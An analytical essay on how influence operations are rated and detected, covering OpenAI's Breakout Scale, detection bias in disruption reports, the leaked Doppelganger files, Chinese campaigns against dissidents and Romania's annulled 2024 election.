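In May 2024, OpenAI's first report devoted to influence operations rated all five operations it described Category 2 or lower. OpenAI has since given higher ratings, but this doesn't mean that AI has made operations more effective. The operators of Dark Clark mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content. Operations were also planting articles before chatbots existed. Indian Chronicles ran for 15 years and repeatedly got its material into the Indian news agency ANI. OpenAI's *Disrupting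 malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese operator who used AI to help write anti-American articles and placed them in mainstream Latin American outlets. But an editor still has to accept the article, or someone has to pay for it to run.

### How a handful of articles can outrank 150,000 views

Trolling Stone ranks higher on the Breakout Scale than Fish Food or Stop News, although its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, on pages with a few hundred followers. One Fish Food post on X had more than 150,000 views. Stop News's YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but it ranks lowest of the three because OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them.

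One argument for this order is that a channel's regular viewers may already agree with it, while a regional news site can bring the same claims to people who would never follow a pro-Russian account. Readers may also trust the claims more because a news site published them. But this argument depends on people reading the articles, and OpenAI gave no readership figures for those that Trolling Stone and No Bell placed. It also could not confirm how Trolling Stone's articles came to be accepted.

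That matters because Nimmo's description of Category 4 is mostly about journalists who report an operation's claims. An operator who submits a finished article, or pays to publish one, has an easier task. Fish Food's main user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of client services, which included paid publications in French-language media. By OpenAI's reasoning, one such purchase could have moved Fish Food from Category 3 to Category 4, even if nobody read the article.

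The scale is also ordinal, so it ranks operations without measuring how far apart they are. Category 4 is not twice Category 2, and an average of several ratings has no clear meaning. Two operations in the same category can reach very different numbers of people.

Similar tweets from Fish Food also got very different numbers of views. The main user produced seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most viewed got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI inferred that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the tweets.

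The first part of that inference is reasonable, though six tweets are very few and their wording differed. Follower counts may not explain the whole gap in views, because the larger account had roughly 700 times as many followers as the smaller one but its tweet had more than 2,600 times as many views. The tweets show that text that is easy to produce does not automatically attract an audience, but they cannot show how much AI authorship mattered, because AI wrote all six. Researchers would need to compare AI-written and human-written posts from the same accounts to find that out.

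### Operations that don't need to spread widely

Some operations may work without reaching a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that need to go viral but has limits when applied to others, and that analysts need a wider framework.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an operation of this kind in April 2025. A business that sold influence to several clients had used Claude to manage more than 100 fake political personas on social media. Claude wrote comments for the personas and chose whether each should like, share, answer or ignore other people's posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their content went viral, and Anthropic concluded that the operators cared more about lasting engagement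 than a burst of attention.

Such an operation can do what its clients want even if no newspaper or celebrity notices it, so it could run for years without rising above Category 3. Its exact rating would depend on whether an exchange between a persona and a real user counts as reaching a new community. Lasting contact might also persuade people, as contact with real creators did in the experiment by Chmel and colleagues. The scale could miss such an effect, though Anthropic did not measure whether the fake personas changed anyone's mind.

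The scale is also a poor guide to operations aimed at a few people. One forged letter to an official could succeed without spreading publicly, and harassment can silence a critic even if the critic's followers never see it. OpenAI did not rate the Chinese "cyber special operations" against dissidents that it described in February 2026. It also wrote that the Burke Institute campaign mattered less for its audience than for the infrastructure it had built, which the operators could have expanded later.

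Nimmo answered much of this criticism in advance. His chapter presents the scale as a way to compare operations while they are still running and the evidence is incomplete. He says investigators should revise a rating when they learn more, and he leaves actual impact to later research with much larger datasets. He also wants investigators to publish a rating with their findings, so that they don't make an obscure operation famous by describing it without context.

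This is a good defence of the low ratings. When OpenAI puts a network in Category 1, journalists have a reason not to treat it as a threat to democracy. High ratings can encourage them to treat a network as one, especially since OpenAI gives the ratings under the heading "Impact". A reader could easily take Category 4 to mean that Trolling Stone influenced public opinion in Argentina, when OpenAI's evidence is only that some regional news sites published its articles.

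## What disruption reports can miss

Of the eight operations that OpenAI rated between October 2025 and October 2026, three reached Category 4 or higher. OpenAI described nearly all of the eight in disruption reports, which are public accounts of what a platform or AI company found and shut down. Operations that nobody finds are never rated, so the success rate in these reports could be too high or too low, depending on which operations are easier to find.

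### From detected operations to all operations

Suppose a share p of all operations succeeds. Investigators detect each success with probability s and each failure with probability f. Then:

success rate among detected operations = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 operations, 50 succeed, so the true success rate is 5%. If investigators find 20% of the successes and 60% of the failures, they report on 10 successes and 570 failures, a success rate of 1.7%. If they instead find 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, they report on 45 successes and 95 failures, a success rate of 32%. The reported rate matches the true rate only if investigators find the same share of successes as of failures.

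The formula can also estimate the base rate from a reported success rate. If reaching Category 4 counts as success, OpenAI's three out of eight would fit a base rate of about 6% if successes were nine times as easy to detect as failures, or about 64% if they were a third as easy. Nobody knows the real detection ratio, because measuring it would require a list of the operations that investigators missed.

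Disruption reports could be biased toward either successes or failures. Journalists, rival politicians and the platform's own staff tend to notice posts that spread widely, which makes highly visible successes easy to find. But many failures are also easy to find, because software can detect operators who post the same text from hundreds of new accounts, even if nobody reads the posts. The hardest operations to find may be those that succeed without attracting wide attention, such as a persona that a few activists trust, or threats that persuade a critic to stop writing.

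Masick, in *Twelve (Mis)Steps from Sober Assessments*, makes a similar complaint from the operators' side. Masick, an American officer who had assessed US military influence work, was responding to a 2022 report by the research company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory on a pro-Western network of fake accounts. The report stressed how little engagement the network got. Masick objects that the researchers had only the accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed, a "limited, nonrandom sample" of the campaign, and that people who read without reacting don't show up in the data. Someone in that job has an obvious interest in believing that low engagement can hide success, and silent readers may well be unpersuaded, but the objection about sampling is sound.

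Takedowns also affect what researchers can measure. When Meta took down the Facebook pages of No Bell, the operation that placed pro-Russian articles in Africa, one page had about 3,000 followers and three new ones had almost none, according to OpenAI. Meta removed the new pages before anyone could tell whether they would have found readers. Early takedowns therefore add failures to the record that might have become successes, and this happens more often as investigators improve.

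Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by comparing two catches, and a similar comparison of two companies' findings can estimate how many operations exist, including those neither has found. If one company finds 100 operations, another finds 60, and 30 are on both lists, then the first company found half of the second company's operations. That suggests it found about half of all operations, so the total is about 200. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but companies share leads. OpenAI, for example, began investigating No Bell after a tip from Meta. If 20 of the 30 shared cases came from such tips, the second company found only 40 operations by itself, 10 of which the first also found, and the estimate doubles to 400.

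Other kinds of dependence make the estimate too high. An AI company has little chance of finding an operation that never uses its models, and a social media platform may miss one that works mainly through news sites. Two companies that look in different places will have few cases in common, even if together they have found most of the operations that exist.

### What operators tell their paymasters

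Leaked documents come from the operators, so they don't depend on the companies' view. The best-documented case is the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Russian contractor behind the campaign known as Doppelganger. From 2022 the campaign copied the websites of newspapers such as *Der Spiegel* and the *Washington Post*, added one invented story to each copy and posted comments on social media that linked to the story. In August 2024 an anonymous source gave about 3,000 of the agency's files to the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the Estonian outlet Delfi.

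Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, read the files and described them in a podcast, *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about the agency's work. The first sentence of a promotional video made for the Russian presidential administration included the name "Doppelganger", which Western investigators had coined. In some internal reports, the agency boasted about being exposed before it gave any figures for what its staff had done. Rid concluded that the agency's most important audience was its client, the Kremlin.

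The agency also took credit for arguments that Americans had started themselves. Its staff monitored the foreign press and amplified existing divisions, and they sometimes suggested that American politicians had picked up their material. Rid found the record-keeping so careless that he would not accept such a claim as proof that the agency had even done what it described.

Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) of Lund University studied the same leak in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* and judged that others had overestimated the campaign's impact. They also found that countermeasures did not have the intended effect, because the agency used them to strengthen its own position.

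A second leak shows the same habits a year later, with more dangerous methods. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes several dozen files, many without a clear author, that point to the SDA and the presidential administration. One is a report on an operation in September 2025 in which a group left severed pig heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. A Serbian court later convicted three men and found that they had acted under the direction of Russian intelligence. The leaked report ends with a long list of news articles about the attack. Another file reports more than 86 million views for a false story that Ukraine's president had bought his mother an apartment in Dubai.

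Nobody outside has confirmed the figure of 86 million views, and a view is only an early step toward any effect. The press did cover the pig heads, and that coverage mattered to the plan, since a provocation meant to frighten Muslims and embarrass the French government can hardly work unless people hear of it. But the list of articles does not show whether relations between communities got any worse. Platforms also cannot disrupt what happens offline. This operation's central act took place on the street, and it came to light through police work and a leak.

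Leaks also have a selection problem. The SDA was careless about security, and a more careful agency may be both harder to steal from and better at running influence operations.

Rid remarked, half joking, that people can make money by overstating the effect of disinformation in Washington and Brussels as well as in Moscow, and that Washington might pay best. Companies that publish disruption reports have more mixed motives. A platform looks vigilant if it exposes a dangerous enemy and safe if the enemy achieved nothing, so it benefits most from reporting that it caught a serious operation early. Such a report can be true, but the company decides which cases to publish, and outsiders seldom learn about the rest.

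### China's "cyber special operations"

OpenAI's February 2026 account of a Chinese campaign illustrates these problems, because much of it relies on what an operator told ChatGPT. In mid-October 2025 the operator, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who became prime minister that month. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the operator returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it.

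The status report included a hashtag that translates roughly as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for it and found it on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, attached to memes that accused Takaichi of far-right links. By 28 November, no video on the YouTube channel they found had more than four views, the posts on X typically had no engagement, and the most viewed meme on Pixiv had been seen 108 times. According to the user's own report, platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so some posts may have drawn more views or engagement before they disappeared.

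Other prompts described a much larger effort to silence Chinese dissidents. The evidence for its parts varies a great deal.

| What the operator described | What OpenAI found | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spreading fake obituaries of the dissident Jie Lijian | An X account that posted one in August 2023, when Voice of America also found such posts spreading | Who ran the account |
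| Filing thousands of false complaints to get Hui Bo's X account restricted | The account was restricted in November 2025, and impostors appeared in searches for his name | Whether anyone filed the complaints, and whether they caused the restriction |
| Posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | No public trace | Whether it happened |
| Making dissidents post less or give up | Three accounts named as targets were still active on 30 November 2025 | Who gave up, and why |

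The programme's scale is mostly claimed rather than confirmed. OpenAI describes at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, but the staffing figure comes from the user's drafts, one of which mentioned 300 operators in a single province. OpenAI acknowledges it cannot prove or disprove everything the user said. The matches it found make the overall account more believable, since an outsider would be unlikely to know about an obscure hashtag before it spread, but they do not confirm any particular number.

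In the drafts, the user also recorded that the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. That is under 0.3% of the posts. Even those counts may include reactions from the operation's own accounts.

OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, a newsletter that accompanied the report, argues that anyone who judges Chinese operations by likes and retweets is "missing the point", and proposes measuring "institutional capacity" instead. Likes and retweets are indeed the wrong measure for the campaign against dissidents, which was meant to silence people. But capacity is an input, like the IRA's budget, and only weak evidence of results, particularly if the staff write their own progress reports.

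The active accounts in the table are also weak evidence of failure. They belong to prominent people who have put up with harassment for years. Someone who quit after a month of threats may have had few followers to notice, and OpenAI's report names none of the dissidents who supposedly gave up. The campaign against Takaichi appears to have failed, but the campaign against dissidents could have succeeded in many cases without leaving evidence that an AI company could find.

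### When the reaction has the larger effect

Eady and colleagues, who found no detectable effect of the IRA's tweets, suggested that the Russian campaign of 2016 may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded. Their study did not test for this second-order effect. To do so, researchers would have to separate the effect of stories about Russian trolls from the effect of everything else that damaged trust after 2016, including American politicians' own claims of fraud.

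The Russian files at least show that some people in Moscow wanted such an effect. Laine and colleagues quote a message from the second leak whose writer argues that the more Russia takes part in influence campaigns, "the stronger the image of a global Russian power", which would imply that getting caught does Russia little harm.

Rid goes further and calls the SDA effective "because we are making them more effective by being so afraid of them". This uses the word loosely. The files show that alarmed coverage helped the agency impress its client, and perhaps get more money, but they don't show that it made Germans or Americans more anxious or changed how they voted. Rid doesn't want journalists to keep quiet, but he argues that exposure helps most when it comes with action, such as seizing web addresses, and that minor operations are better described to specialists than on a front page.

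### Romania's annulled election

The strongest reaction to a suspected influence operation so far came in Romania. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a nationalist outsider who had campaigned largely on TikTok, won the first round of the presidential election with 23% of the vote. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence documents that described a coordinated campaign on TikTok and compared it with Russian campaigns. The Constitutional Court annulled the election two days later.

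Many people abroad concluded that Russia had nearly picked Romania's president, but the court's reasons were different. Rachieru (2026), in *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment*, lists the three grounds as the office of the current president, Nicușor Dan, summarised them in November 2026 in reply to AUR, a nationalist opposition party:

- Opaque use of digital technology, including social media algorithms, with opaque funding behind it, had given one candidate a large advantage in exposure.
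- Election advertising without the legally required labels had done the same.
- One candidate had declared no campaign spending at all, despite being highly visible.

None of these requires a foreign state. On 27 November, Dan told reporters that the court had annulled the election over undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence (Popescu, 2026, *VIDEO Nicușor Dan*). He then clarified that he was speaking only about the legal basis, and that Russia may still have tried to manipulate the vote (ACTMedia, 2026, *Decision to annul elections was not based directly on Russian interference*). On 3 December, he said that a forthcoming report would detail Georgescu's connections with Russia (Ionescu and Dinu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). Such connections would be important, but they would not establish who ran the TikTok campaign or how many voters it won.

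At least some of the money appears to have been Romanian. In December 2024 the investigative outlet Snoop reported that tax officials had traced one TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu to payments by the National Liberal Party, which was then in government. Any votes those videos won him were not a Russian success. Prosecutors charged Georgescu in September 2025, but over an alleged plot to stir up violence after the annulment, so the case doesn't settle whether a Russian operation won him votes.

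Dan's office argues that the online campaign changed the result. Georgescu was polling at 3% two weeks before the vote and got 23%, and the office calls the effect evident. It also concedes, as Rachieru reports, that the court's evidence was incomplete at the time, but says that later checks have supported the court and that judges need not measure a campaign's impact. That may be legally sound, but the polling argument only compares support before and after, without estimating what would have happened otherwise. The polls may have missed many of Georgescu's supporters, and voters angry with the governing parties might have moved to him late anyway.

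Yet the illegal promotion could have affected who reached the run-off even if it caused only part of the jump. Georgescu finished about 3.8 points ahead of the third-placed candidate, Prime Minister Marcel Ciolacu. If the promotion accounted for a fifth of the 20-point rise, he would have missed the run-off without it. An effect of that size is quite possible, but nobody has shown that it occurred.

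Georgescu never took office, but that doesn't prove the affair was a Russian failure either. Election officials barred him from the repeat election in May 2025, which Dan won, so the result doesn't show whether the videos persuaded people. If Russia mainly wanted Romanians to doubt their democracy, a cancelled election may have served it better than a Georgescu presidency. A covert operation that led a court to annul an election would belong in Category 6 of the Breakout Scale even if it won no votes.

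### Fewer investigators, fewer reports

The number of operations the public hears about depends heavily on who is looking and what they are willing to publish. Before the 2016 election, American intelligence agencies made one public statement about Russian interference, in October. By the autumn of 2024 they were issuing updates roughly every week, according to Jurecic and colleagues, and the Justice Department had published a long affidavit about Doppelganger. Russia, China and Iran may well have been more active in 2024 than in 2016, as Rid believes, but we can't conclude that from the increase in announcements.

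The US government then dismantled much of this capacity before the midterm elections of November 2026. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed his department's office for countering foreign information manipulation, accusing the office of censoring Americans. In August the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she would wind down the centre that coordinated intelligence on foreign influence. Outside government, Stanford had already let its Internet Observatory shrink in 2024, and Meta had closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to track how posts spread on Facebook.

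In the invented example with 50 successes among 1,000 operations, investigators who find 20% of successes and 60% of failures publish 580 cases. If both detection rates halve, they publish 290. There are still 1,000 operations, and the success rate among published cases is still 1.7%, but to a newspaper reader foreign interference would appear to have fallen by half.

Real cuts are unlikely to reduce detection of all operations equally. Platforms and AI companies can still spot clusters of fake accounts, but they can't intercept a foreign official's messages or compel a bank to hand over records. According to Laine and colleagues, an FBI agent testified in the 2024 affidavit that the SDA was under the "direction and control" of the Russian presidential administration. Without that kind of work, investigators are more likely to miss operations that rely on secret payments or private contacts,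 and less likely to identify the sponsors of those they do find. Anyone comparing the cases reported around the 2026 midterms with those reported in 2024 would therefore need to allow for the loss of investigators before inferring a change in foreign activity.
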